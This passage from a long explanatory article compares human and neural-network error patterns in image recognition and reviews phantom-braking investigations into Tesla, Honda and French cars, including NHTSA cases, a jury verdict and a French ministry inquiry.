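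When two observers differ in accuracy, a low kappa may reflect that gap in skill rather than a difference in the kind of error. If one is right on 95% of the pictures and the other on 75%, they must disagree on at least 20%, even if the second misjudges every picture that the first does. Their kappa can then be at most 0.27.

### Ten people and sixteen networks

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition at the time, build up an answer from small patches of the picture. The human answers came from an earlier experiment in which ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair.

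Humans and machines were both about 96% accurate on ordinary photographs, which left few errors to compare, so the main tests used altered pictures. These were 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 "cue conflict" pictures, in which software had given one object the surface of another (for example, a cat's outline with an elephant's skin).

The table gives the kappas for the cue-conflict pictures. The last column converts the kappas into errors, assuming both observers are 90% accurate.

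| Pair | Kappa | Of 10 errors by one, how many the other repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 | 4.0 |
| AlexNet (a 2012 network) and a person | 0.080 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-50 (a widely used network) and a person | 0.068 | 1.6 |
| CORnet-S (a network modelled on the brain) and a person | 0.066 | 1.6 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 | 7.4 |

By chance alone, the other observer would repeat one error in ten. So the networks' errors were almost unrelated to people's errors on these pictures and on the line drawings. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made errors somewhat more like people's on silhouettes, but not on the other altered pictures.

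The networks' errors also resembled one another more than people's errors did in all three experiments with altered pictures. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between two networks from different design families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. CORnet-S made nearly the same errors as ResNet-50, although its designers had built it to imitate the visual system of primates and it had led a ranking of brain-like models.

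If a car has a second network to check the first, and the two have a kappa of 0.71, the second will repeat about seven of every ten errors the first makes and catch fewer than three. A person would catch more than eight. An attentive driver is therefore a much better check than another network trained in the same way, if the driver has time to act, which the owner of the L9 hardly had.

### How far to trust the numbers

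Some of the gap between people and networks comes from their difference in accuracy. On the silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%. Two observers with those scores cannot have a kappa above 0.56, however similar their errors are. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low human–machine consistency found in 2020 at least partly to this mismatch.

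That work compared networks with monkeys and got a milder result. The average kappa was 0.13 between a network and the monkeys' brain activity, 0.23 between two networks, and 0.22 between the monkeys, so the networks were about as alike as the monkeys were. The proposed explanation is that networks share biases in their decoders, the last step that turns internal values into a label, which makes their answers more alike than their internal values. A car acts on the label, however, so a decoder bias that many networks share still produces shared errors on the road.

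Chance also makes these comparisons difficult. Klein and colleagues showed that with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval around a kappa is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap researchers were trying to measure between people and networks. They then recalculated the results for 52 networks from a larger 2021 data set with 17 kinds of distortion. People still resembled one another more than any network resembled them, and the overall ranking of the networks stayed largely the same when they resampled the data. But each network's interval overlapped its neighbour's, so the order of networks with similar scores could be due to chance. The small differences between AlexNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S in the table above are therefore too uncertain to interpret. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures for each observer, hard enough that accuracy is about 75%.

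Later networks score higher. *LAION-C* (2025), a test for models trained on huge collections of web images, reports kappas between models and people of 0.15 to 0.45. Its pictures were different, which may explain part of the rise.

### Errors in labelling photographs

The 2020 experiments used strange pictures, and the networks had never trained on line drawings. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, used ordinary small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, including automobiles, trucks, birds and ships. They trained 13 classifiers on 40,000 of the photographs with three sets of human labels, including the annotators' mistakes. On another 10,000 photographs, the people were right 82 to 83% of the time and the classifiers 84.5 to 90%.

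The classifiers learned from people's labels and ended up more accurate than those people, since one annotator's slips largely average out over thousands of examples. However, the classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as one another, and these differed from the people's mistakes. Training each classifier on a different annotator's labels did not change this pattern, and neither did changing the network design.

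Liu and colleagues then ranked the pictures by difficulty. When they measured difficulty by a classifier's confidence, the classifiers' accuracy rose steeply with confidence (a slope of 1.00), while people's barely changed (0.11). People did better than the classifiers on the pictures where the classifiers were least confident. When the researchers instead measured difficulty by people's response times or by how much people disagreed, both people and classifiers did worse on the harder pictures.

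Someone supervising a machine has good reason to take extra care in difficult scenes, because a picture that is hard for a person will probably be hard for the classifier too. A picture that looks easy to a person is much weaker evidence that the classifier will get it right, because some of the pictures that were difficult for the classifiers were not difficult for people at all. The classifiers' low confidence scores would have flagged many of these pictures, but a driver does not see the scores.

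The human labels in this comparison came from annotators who were far less accurate than a careful person can be on such simple categories, and some of their errors were probably lapses of attention. Different people lapse on different pictures, which would make their errors look less alike than they are when people concentrate.

### From slightly blurred to unrecognisable

Drivers look at the road through rain, fog and darkness, so it matters whether networks and people fail alike as a picture gets worse. Earlier researchers graded distortions by their technical settings, which can't be used to judge whether a given amount of blur is as bad as a given loss of contrast. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) instead calculated how far human accuracy fell below its level on clean pictures for each of 65 combinations of distortion and strength. They then used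 a statistical method to sort the conditions into four groups: clean or nearly so, moderately hard, severely hard, and impossible. They left the last group out of the comparison because people were only guessing.

One study used error consistency and a second, stricter measure, which counts how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. People largely failed on the same moderately hard pictures, often because the distortion had made an object look like a particular other thing. On severely hard pictures, their errors varied more from person to person.

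Which networks came closest to people depended on the severity:

| Type of network | Moderately hard pictures | Severely hard pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Close to the vision-language models | Furthest from people; near zero kappa under blur and random noise |
| Vision transformers, which relate distant parts of the picture to one another | Furthest from people | About level with the vision-language models |
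| Vision-language models, trained on pictures together with text | Among the closest | Among the closest |

No network agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with one another. Vision transformers were often more accurate than convolutional networks on clean pictures, but their errors were less like people's when the pictures were mildly distorted, so higher accuracy again did not mean more humanlike errors.

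The convolutional networks made errors rather like people's when images were slightly degraded, but completely unlike people's when images were badly degraded. If a car's network behaves this way, road tests in good weather may not show how it will fail in bad weather, and a driver who has learned its habits in drizzle will be wrong about it in heavy spray. However, most of the models in this experiment are several years old, and each condition had only four human participants.

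### Why networks fail where people do not

The first explanation is shortcut learning, or relying on a cue that predicts the right answer in training data but not in general. Training adjusts a network until its outputs are correct, whatever cue produces them. For example, the depth network MonoDepth depended on the dark edge under a car.

Training does not by itself remove a shortcut. Suppose a million training pictures contain something shaped like a van, and in 100 of them it is only a printed van. A network that labels every van shape as a van is right 99.99% of the time. Learning to look for a frame and posts as well would raise its accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so training to improve average accuracy would do very little to teach it that rule.

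Geirhos's group reported in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet rely too much on surface texture as a shortcut, whereas people go by shape. The kappas were so low on cue-conflict pictures partly because those pictures set the two cues against each other. Xu and colleagues suggest that reliance on texture also explains why the convolutional networks collapsed under severe blur, which removes fine surface detail but leaves the coarse outline that people can still use. Vision transformers depend less on texture.

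Texture probably had little to do with the L9's error, since a photograph of a van has both the texture and the outline of a van. It could matter more for a real vehicle with an unusual surface, such as a truck covered in snow or with a mural on its side.

Another explanation is that the training data contain very few examples of rare scenes. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) notes that a network trained on upright motorcycles may not recognise one lying on the ground after an accident. Engineers usually respond by collecting more examples, but she doubts that they can collect enough, because every new sensor and condition requires more data. If a scene occurs once in 10 million km, a fleet that records 100 million km will capture it about ten times.

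Cummings thinks the deeper problem is that these systems reason only from the bottom up, assembling an answer from edges and patches. People also reason from the top down, using what they expect of the world to interpret what they see. A driver can therefore work out where a snow-covered lane marking runs, recognise a stop sign behind a branch, and know that a van cannot hang in the air. A detector that outputs boxes and labels does not check whether an object could be there unless engineers add that step, as Nassi's group did with four small networks.

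She wrote that machine learning "fundamentally lacks" this ability. That was a fair description of the detectors of that time, but large models trained on both pictures and text have since weakened the claim about machine learning in general. Xu and colleagues suspect that knowledge learned from language is one reason such models err more like people.

These explanations can all be true at once. Printed vans are rare in the data, so relying on a shortcut barely increases the network's training error, and without a model of the scene, no later part of the system corrects the resulting mistake. The experiments cannot show how much each factor contributed to any one crash.

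### Are the errors converging?

The strongest evidence for convergence comes from Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*. They asked nine models from 2017 to 2025 to describe 200 pictures. Half were a random sample of simple scenes from a standard collection, and half were film frames of complicated social situations, such as a nurse giving a boy an injection. Twenty people described each picture, and other people voted for the best description, which became the reference.

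The four older models' descriptions of the film frames were worse than even the poorest human ones. Descriptions from the five newer models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 3, were about as close to the standard as the best of the remaining human descriptions. These models did just as well on 100 pictures that had never been online, so memorising the films does not explain their results. Missed, misnamed and invented objects had nearly disappeared.

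The one remaining difference was that the models sometimes relied on a different part of the picture than people did. The researchers found this by covering a third of each picture at a time to see which part mattered most to the description. This difference harmed the descriptions less than any other kind of error, but a model that gives the right answer from the wrong part of the picture may fail when that part changes, much as MonoDepth did without the shadow.

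Two benchmarks from November 2026 point the other way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers tested 18 models, and the five best were right on 96 to 98% of single tries. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than on questions about text.

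Models score much lower on the second benchmark. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions about pictures, and three people independently answered each one correctly. Eight models had three tries per question, and a question counted as solved if any try was right. GPT-6 Astra did best both overall (65.6%) and on counting (27.5%).

The results are consistent given how each group chose its pictures. Murlidaran and Eckstein used scenes they had not selected to be hard for machines. Su and colleagues removed the questions that models already found easy. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five test models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they also wanted failures that would look absurd. Tests built this way find weaknesses efficiently, but their failure rates don't measure how often models fail in ordinary life.

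Human and machine errors seem to be becoming more alike on typical scenes, but in unusual scenes machines still make mistakes that no attentive person would make. How reassuring this is depends on the task. Software that describes pictures mainly needs to handle typical scenes, while a car passes so many objects that it needs to be right about nearly all of them.

### Whether the comparison is fair

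Each of the five best models in Kelly and colleagues' test solved every group of questions at least once in four tries, so they evidently had the ability but did not use it every time. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish competence from performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models, defining competence as the internal knowledge behind a capacity and performance as observable behaviour. A machine's strange failure may come from a deep lack of understanding, or only from a test that put it at a disadvantage.

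The experiments above put both people and models at a disadvantage in some ways. Geirhos and colleagues' human participants had a fifth of a second to look at each image, far less than a driver has on a clear road. The networks had to recognise silhouettes and line drawings, which people have known since childhood but the networks had never trained on. The networks had also learned 1,000 narrow categories, which the researchers translated into the 16 that people chose from. In HumanSightBench, some models received a smaller copy of the picture, and a model cannot count objects that merge when the picture is shrunk.

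These differences are real. People outscored the networks on line drawings partly because they could transfer what they knew about real objects, which is itself an important difference. On the road, the software's performance determines what happens, and its underlying competence does not help a road user behind a braking car. The distinction between performance and competence matters to the engineer who has to repair the fault, because a better camera can fix errors caused by low resolution but will not remove a learned shortcut.

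Comparisons may also give people too much credit. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a bias called anthropofabulation, which is scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. HumanSightBench contains no human errors because its designers discarded every question that any of the three people got wrong. Liu and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, mislabelled nearly one simple photograph in five. People also make systematic visual errors. When three circles with a wedge cut out of each are arranged in the right way, most people see a bright triangle that isn't there.

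The objection is weaker against using a reference driver, who is by definition attentive and competent. But it is a good reason to measure what attentive drivers do, for example by showing them the same recordings, instead of assuming they would always respond correctly. The same problem arises when radiologists disagree with a machine, because the radiologists may be wrong.

### Errors that people can anticipate

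*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) approaches the subject from security. Society has built many safeguards around the errors people typically make. Casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they repeat a task for too long, and hospital staff write on a patient's limb so that the surgeon operates on the correct one. Human errors also tend to cluster in subjects a person knows poorly, such as calculus, and the person will often admit to not knowing.

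Schneier and Sanders argue that errors by AI systems, and by language models in particular, lack these patterns. The errors come at seemingly random times and do not cluster around particular topics, and the system shows no sign of ignorance when it makes them. A safeguard that relies on noticing hesitation will not catch them. Schneier and Sanders concede that people also make random, incomprehensible mistakes, but point out that such mistakes are rare and often signal a more serious problem, and that we tend not to put people who make them in charge of decisions. They want to confine AI decision-making to applications that suit its actual abilities.

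People have trouble guessing where a vision network will fail, as shown by the weak link between human and machine difficulty in Liu and colleagues' data. But the failures are not random. Different networks share failures, classifiers' confidence scores partly predict them, and among current models they concentrate in visual perception. Some also repeat, as when Andy Weedman's Tesla stopped at the same printed stop sign on every pass.

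This makes the problem easier to solve than Schneier and Sanders suggest, at least for carmakers. Someone who collects records from many cars can find an error that recurs at the same place or on the same kind of object. An individual driver sees too few errors in one car to notice the pattern. New drivers learn within a few weeks that rain and darkness are dangerous, but no comparable experience teaches them that a certain advertisement is dangerous.

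### From pictures to brakes

The image experiments measure whether an observer names an object correctly, but braking depends on whether the object is in the road. In Geirhos and colleagues' test, a network that calls a van a truck has made an error, but a car using that network would still brake correctly. The L9's software probably would have passed a naming test on the billboard, because the picture did show vans. Its fatal mistake was placing them on the road, which naming tests do not measure.

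The pictures are also still, whereas a car tracks objects over many frames and discards detections that come and go. This filtering would remove some of the errors of an inconsistent model of the kind Kelly and colleagues describe, but not a consistent error such as the billboard. And kappa gives every failure the same weight, whether it leads to a missed pedestrian or a light touch of the brakes.

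These tests also can't measure how often cars brake falsely on the road, because they use too few pictures and researchers choose hard ones. The networks tested also differ from those in cars. Carmakers rarely publish their networks, which must answer within a fraction of a second on a chip in the car, so we can learn little about them from a large model that reasons for several seconds.

The experiments establish that a network can match or exceed a person's accuracy and still make quite different errors, and that networks with similar training tend to fail together. Both findings matter for a fleet of cars with identical software. Carmakers could run a similar test with recordings they already have. An engineer could take short clips from just before the car braked by itself, mix in clips of real hazards and of hazards that the software missed, and ask attentive drivers to decide at each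 moment whether they would brake hard. The engineer could then measure error consistency for the decision to brake. Under Klein and colleagues' advice, the test would need at least 1,000 clips, difficult enough for people to get about a quarter of them wrong. The first clips to examine would be those that every driver got right and the software got wrong.

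## Tesla and Honda cars that brake with nothing ahead, 2021 to 2026

Carmakers rarely release the recordings that would show what the software detected before a needless stop, so the public has to rely on owners' complaints. American owners can send theirs to NHTSA, whose Office of Defects Investigation looks for groups of complaints that describe the same fault. The office starts with a preliminary evaluation and moves stronger cases to an engineering analysis, a required step before the agency can demand a recall, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2024).

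In February 2022 the office opened two preliminary evaluations five days apart, one of Tesla's cruise control and the other of Honda's AEB. Owners have linked dozens of crashes to Honda's system, while NHTSA found none in the Tesla case.

### Tesla's cruise control

NHTSA opened the Tesla case on 16 February 2022 with a one-page summary, *ODI Resume* (2022). It had received 354 complaints in nine months about Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022, a group of about 416,000 cars. Owners said that with driver assistance on, the cars braked sharply at highway speed without warning, apparently at random, and often several times in one drive.

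By 4 May the count of reports had reached 758. That day NHTSA (2022) asked Tesla whether AEB had activated in each incident, how fast the car was going before and after, how hard it had braked, whether video existed, and what target the software had detected. It also asked for the distance each car had driven with the function on, and for Tesla's results from tests with shadow patterns, glare on the horizon, metal bridges and changes in the car's pitch. Tesla could be fined up to $24,423 a day for each violation if its answers were incomplete. With the requested data, an engineer could probably explain most of the events one by one.

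NHTSA sent a second request in July 2024 and closed the case, which by then covered 695,000 cars, on 29 June 2026. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the car typically lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed over one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

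There may have been no crashes because the braking was too mild or too brief to close the gap to the car behind. Losing 15 mph in two seconds means braking at about 3.4 metres per second squared, less than half as hard as an emergency stop. A driver following 1.5 seconds behind at 70 mph has a gap of 47 metres. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by only about 4 metres before the second car starts to brake. A full emergency stop would use up all 47 metres. At the top of NHTSA's range, losing 20 mph in one second means braking at 8.9 metres per second squared, close to the limit of the tyres on a dry road. Even then, the braking is so brief that a following driver who is paying attention should have room.

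NHTSA stated that this braking was not AEB. It happened only with Autopilot, Full Self-Driving or the cruise control switched on, whereas AEB in these cars works all the time and gives audible and visible warnings when it acts. So the case is weak evidence about how often Tesla's emergency braking is wrong.

### How many reports Tesla had

Tesla held 25,731 reports of the problem, while NHTSA had received 1,182. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 25,900 in all, so Tesla already had most of the cases reported to the agency. The complaints to NHTSA, which the public could see, made up less than 5% of the total.

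The closing file also gives the figure 3,547, labeled only as a count of unique vehicle identification numbers. If that is the number of cars behind all the reports, each had about seven reports, and roughly one car in 200 was affected. This would fit some owners' accounts of repeated braking in a single drive. It would also suggest that something besides the software mattered, since all the cars ran much the same programs. Possible factors include each car's usual route and small differences in how its cameras point.

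The gap between public and private counts was smaller at Honda. In one of the two Honda cases below, the company had 412 reports, about four times NHTSA's 106. Tesla owners may be more likely to report a problem directly to the company, while Honda owners go through dealers. Whatever the reason, the number of complaints to a regulator is a poor measure of how often a problem happens, and an even worse way to compare two carmakers.

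### Shadows as a triggering condition

A triggering condition is a feature of the scene that sets off an unsafe response in a system with no broken parts. Shadows are the main suspected triggering condition in the Tesla case. Many of the complaints described fast, sunny roads with shadows across them, and NHTSA asked about shadow patterns in its first letter. NHTSA has not published a test in which a shadow made one of these cars brake.

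The depth network MonoDepth needed a dark edge under an object to detect it. A plausible mechanism for the braking is that a network that relies on such edges can also detect an object where there is only a dark edge. The height check that would have rejected the vans on Li Auto's billboard would not reject a shadow, because a shadow lies on the road. Software that measures distance from the point of ground contact will get the shadow's distance right and still mistake it for an object.

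The cruise control also has to decide very early whether to brake. A car at 70 mph needs about 160 metres to stop for a parked car if it brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, but only about 60 metres in an emergency stop. Suppose a bridge casts a shadow 10 metres long across the lane, and the car has the illustrative camera from the billboard example, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a height of 1.4 metres above the road.

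| Distance | Height of the shadow in the image | Height of a parked car (1.5 m tall) |
|---|---|---|
| 160 m | 0.5 pixels | 9 pixels |
| 60 m | 3 pixels | 25 pixels |
| 20 m | 23 pixels | 75 pixels |

At 160 metres both are small smudges on the road, and the network has little information to tell them apart. At 20 metres the shadow is a dark patch with lane markings running through it. A false detection caused by the shadow would tend to disappear as the car approached, which fits events that last one to three seconds and do not end in a stop. The drivers' use of the accelerator would produce the same pattern, so the short duration is only weak evidence for this explanation. Production cars may have cameras with a longer focal length, which would put more pixels on both objects.

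An attentive driver doesn't have this problem, because the driver knows where the sun is, can see the bridge, and has probably watched other cars drive through the same shadow.

The complaints are weaker evidence of a link between shadows and false braking than they seem, because NHTSA did not report what share of the events, or of all highway driving, took place in sunshine with shadows on the road. Suppose 70% of the events did. If 35% of highway driving takes place in those conditions, the braking is more than four times as frequent there as elsewhere, but if 60% does, it is only about 1.6 times as frequent. Owners who had read about shadows in the press may also have been more likely to mention them.

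### Removing the radar, and the software fixes

In mid-2021 Tesla stopped using radar in these models and relied on cameras alone. NHTSA cautiously noted a match in timing, writing that Tesla's data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with" this change.

The loss of radar is a plausible cause. A shadow returns no radar echo, so a system that needs both sensors to agree would ignore shadows from trees or passing trucks. It would be less reliable at a bridge, where the echo and the shadow coincide. If the loss of radar was responsible, then, the new false braking should have happened mostly away from bridges. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can check this, because neither has published the locations.

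The timing is not a perfect match either. According to NHTSA, complaints began to rise in November 2021, several months after the change, and totaled only 99 by the end of the year. Sales were growing and Tesla was updating the software throughout, so other changes could have contributed. NHTSA had asked for each car's hardware and software versions and the distance it had driven with the function on. Those figures would allow a comparison of events per mile with and without radar, but the closing file does not include one.

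In February and March 2022 Tesla released two firmware updates aimed at the unexpected braking. Complaints rose at first, from a little over one a day in the previous nine months to about five a day between 16 February and 4 May. Many of the new complaints were probably about earlier events, from owners who had just learned of NHTSA's interest. NHTSA also noted that complaints coincided with a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage.

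Complaints later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. A fall that large very likely means the braking itself became rarer. It is harder to credit the two updates in particular, because Tesla has released many others since, and some owners will have stopped complaining or got used to pressing the accelerator.

It is unclear whether the fix made the cars miss more real hazards. A carmaker can reduce false braking by training the network on more pictures of shadowed roads, which need not make it worse at anything else. It can also raise the decision threshold, but this leads to more missed detections. NHTSA's 2022 letter included missed emergency braking in its definition of the problem, but the closing file has no figures on it.

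NHTSA closed the case because it saw "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It took no action against Tesla, but it said that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect, and it can return to the matter.

### Honda's emergency braking

Honda calls its AEB the Collision Mitigation Braking System, which uses a radar and a camera. According to a summary of the Honda file in *Forward Collision Avoidance*, a page on CarComplaints.com, the preliminary evaluation dates from 21 February 2022 and originally covered CR-V SUVs from 2017 to 2019 and Accord saloons from 2018 and 2019. Owners alleged that the cars braked suddenly with no apparent obstruction ahead.

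In April 2024 NHTSA upgraded its Honda investigation to an engineering analysis and added model year 2022, for a total of about 3 million cars. It had received 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. With Honda's own reports added and each car counted once, the totals were 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. Carrier Management describes all 2,876 reports as consumer complaints, but that figure evidently includes reports from other sources. AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* gives the number of injuries as 112, presumably because some incidents hurt more than one person.

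In a second Honda case, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of 295,125 Insight and Passport cars in January 2025, ten months after the preliminary evaluation began (*ODI Resume*, 2025). Three owners alleged a crash. The file's table lists three incidents with injuries, but its text mentions two.

| | Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | Honda CR-V and Accord | Honda Insight and Passport |
|---|---|---|---|
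| Function | Cruise control and assisted driving | AEB | AEB |
| Cars covered | 695,000 | About 3 million | 295,125 |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 | 1,294 | 106 |
| Complaints per 10,000 cars | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| All reports, without duplicates | 25,900 | 2,876 | 475 |
| Crashes alleged | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| Crashes per 1,000 reports | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Position in December 2026 | Closed in June 2026 without a recall | Apparently still open | Apparently still open |

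Teslas drew about four times as many complaints per car, but all the reported crashes involved Hondas. If Tesla's reports had involved crashes as often as those about the CR-V and Accord, there would have been about 420 crashes, or about 60 if only 3,547 cars were involved. The difference is too large to be chance. One would expect it if Tesla's cruise control slows the car briefly while Honda's emergency system brakes as hard as it can.

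The Honda crashes are allegations, and NHTSA has not published a finding that AEB caused any of them. It apparently has not closed either analysis or asked for a recall. The CR-V and Accord case has lasted more than four and a half years.

### Honda's answer and the jury's verdict

Honda told NHTSA that some customers "possibly had an inadequate understanding" of the system and its limitations. This may be true of some cases. When the car in front slows to turn off the road, an attentive driver can see that it will soon be out of the way, while the software detects only that the gap is closing fast. If the car then brakes, its owner could describe it as braking for nothing, even though there was a car ahead.

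That explanation does not fit complaints in which the road was empty. Whether braking counts as false also depends on the standard used. If an attentive, competent driver would not have braked, an emergency stop was a false activation, whether or not the manual mentions it.

Many owners told NHTSA that their dealers could not reproduce the problem or said the car was operating normally. A dealer who cannot reproduce the problem has little basis for calling it normal.

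Eight years ago, owners also filed a class action, *Cadena v. American Honda*, which at first covered several driver-assistance functions nationwide. By the time of the trial, it covered only emergency braking in 2017 to 2019 CR-Vs and 2018 to 2020 Accords. The class included only people who had bought their cars new from Honda dealers in one of eight states, including California and New York, according to *Honda Collision Mitigation Braking System Lawsuit Trial Nears*.

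The jury found for Honda in a verdict reported in April 2026. Honda argued that no such system can be perfect, that occasional errors do not make it legally defective, and that the owner's manual warns of many limitations. Its lawyers also questioned how worried one plaintiff had been, because he had sold his Accord to the dealer chain CarMax without mentioning the alleged defect or the lawsuit. Honda pointed out that drivers could switch the system off with a button. *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial* reports these details, and the Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord* repeats them.

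The verdict settles whether these buyers had a legal claim. A jury can accept that a system sometimes brakes for nothing and still decide that it is not defective, which is more or less what Honda asked this jury to do. Honda said after the trial that the allegations did not reflect the system's "common real-world performance", a statement compatible with rare false braking. The verdict does not bind NHTSA, which decides whether the safety risk across the fleet justifies a recall.

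Switching off automatic emergency braking with the button ends the false braking, but it also removes a function that roughly halves rear-end crashes. An owner who switches it off because of one frightening stop may be less safe than before.

Before the trial, the plaintiffs asked the judge to tell the jury that Honda had wrongfully withheld evidence and that jurors could treat this as a sign of a defect. The defence called the proposal absurd. The reports of the verdict do not mention whether the judge gave the instruction.

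Another Honda case reached the courts in November 2026. Rastogi's *Honda Faces Lemon Law Trial Over Claims Its Cars Brake Without Warning* describes a California trial over one couple's two cars. Under the state's lemon law, the plaintiffs must show that Honda failed to fix a problem that the owners had repeatedly reported to the dealer. They don't need to show that the technology is faulty in all Hondas, but they must convince a jury that their own cars did what they describe.

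### Why a workshop finds nothing

A dealer learns very little from a short test drive without false braking. Suppose a badly affected car brakes for nothing once every 1,000 km on average. A 20 km test drive would have only about a 2% chance of revealing the fault. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the dealer would have to drive about 3,000 km. If the car did it once every 100,000 km, the dealer would have to drive about 300,000 km.

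A diagnostic tool does not help much either. It reads fault codes, which the car stores when a part fails or a signal goes missing. If the software mistakes a shadow or a bridge for an obstacle, no part has failed, so there may be no code. A scan that finds no codes is good evidence that no sensor has failed, but it does almost nothing to rule out a perception error.

Going back to the same place works better, as it did for Andy Weedman with the printed stop sign. With shadows, the time of day and the season also matter because the shadow moves. The error may also depend on the lane, the speed and the traffic.

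The most direct proof would be the car's own data. Three items would usually be enough:

- whether the driver pressed the brake pedal;
- whether the emergency braking or the cruise control requested the braking;
- what object the software had detected, and at what distance.

NHTSA could demand such data from Tesla by law. An owner normally can't. In France this has become the main complaint.

### The A40 crash and the French inquiry

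In April 2025 Joanna Peyrache was driving a Peugeot 208 on the A40 motorway when it braked to a standstill. The car behind hit it, and several people had minor injuries. She told The Connexion, an English-language newspaper, that the day was clear and there were no cars ahead of her or alongside (*‘120km/h to zero in seconds’*).

Stopping from 120 km/h in three seconds, as in her account, would take a deceleration of 11 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can usually manage. At 8 metres per second squared, it takes a little over 4 seconds and 69 metres. People often misjudge time in an emergency, so this is no reason to doubt that the car braked hard. Her account is still better evidence than some of the coverage. Caradisiac's *Freinages fantômes*, a French article for motorcyclists, describes cars going from 130 km/h to an almost complete stop in a few tenths of a second,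 which no road car can do.

The lack of a warning is more puzzling. Peyrache told French radio that the emergency braking had come on before, at low speed, always for a reason and with a sound or a light. Blick's *Le mystère des «freinages fantômes» sur l'autoroute inquiète* reports that this time there was no sound or light. Either she missed the warning, the system did not give one, or something other than the AEB applied the brakes.

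Police asked for a technical appraisal of the car, but the prosecutor's office declined. Peyrache said this was because nobody had died. So nobody established whether the AEB had activated, although the car's data may well have shown this.

Her appeal for similar accounts brought in about 250 replies by mid-August and more than 600 later. The Ministry of Transport opened an inquiry and gave it to the SSMVM, the service that checks whether vehicles on the French market comply with the rules. The service planned to question manufacturers and run road tests. According to J2R Auto's *Freinage "fantôme"*, the service's technical work since August 2025 has looked at software failures, badly calibrated sensors and weather that disturbs the sensors' signals.

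In October 2025 the Ministère de la Transition écologique added an online questionnaire, *Signalements freinages intempestifs*, which lists more than 30 makes of car. The ministry asks about low sun and shadows, whether the driver was overtaking or had just passed a bridge, and the car's speed before and after the braking. It also asks whether a garage had replaced the windscreen, a camera or a radar, whether the anti-lock brakes had ever needed repair, and whether the owner would let the service examine the car.

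These questions are good because they cover several possible causes. A new windscreen can leave the camera pointing slightly the wrong way, for example, while a fault in the anti-lock brakes would have nothing to do with perception. The answers can only suggest where to look, because they come from people who chose to reply, and the service has no matching record of how often similar cars passed similar bridges without braking. The offer to examine cars is most likely to produce proof.

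### Who has to prove it

In a written question from July 2025, *Rupture d'égalité relatif au mode de preuve des freinages fantômes*, the member of parliament Daubié explains why French owners struggle to prove that a car is defective. They need an independent technical report, which can come from an appraisal that both sides agree to or from one ordered by a court. Carmakers rarely agree to an appraisal. The manufacturer, which may be at fault, also usually locks the car's data behind its own tools, so the owner, an independent garage and the insurer cannot read them.

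Blick reports that a driver called Aurélie is certain she did not brake before a crash that killed her passenger and left her in a coma. Three examinations of her car found no defect. The car had shown electronic problems a few weeks before the crash, but her dealer had found nothing. A court gave her a suspended prison sentence for involuntary manslaughter.

The public accounts do not describe what the experts examined. If they read a record of the brake pedal, the conviction may be well founded. If they only looked for broken parts, they could not have confirmed or ruled out a false activation. Christophe Theuil of the French federation of vehicle appraisers suspects that weather can make the sensors detect objects that are not there, but he told the press that human error remains possible.

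Insurers have to assign blame without knowing the cause. After the A40 crash, the insurer of the following car paid. Marie-Christine Pereira's insurer held her responsible after her Ford Focus stopped on a motorway and hit the safety barrier in August 2025.

Two other members of parliament raised the issue in December 2025. Cordier (2025), in *Dysfonctionnement des systèmes d'assistance avancée à la conduite*, asked for an independent body to test cars in conditions like real traffic, and for a database of cases. Rolland (2025), in *ADAS*, asked about an annual public report of incidents and about legal liability for carmakers and repairers. Neither had received an answer by spring 2026.

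### The complaint at Aix-en-Provence

On 30 June 2026, Caradisiac's *Freinage fantôme* reported that a group of drivers had brought a complaint before the court in Aix-en-Provence. The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over ‘phantom braking’* reports eleven complainants, and Pereira described the alleged offence as endangering others. Their lawyer wants to identify everyone who might be responsible, including the suppliers of the devices. A criminal complaint could lead an investigator to obtain data that owners cannot get themselves.

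The individual accounts differ so much that they probably have several causes:

- Pereira's Focus stopped abruptly at about 100 km/h and veered towards the barrier.
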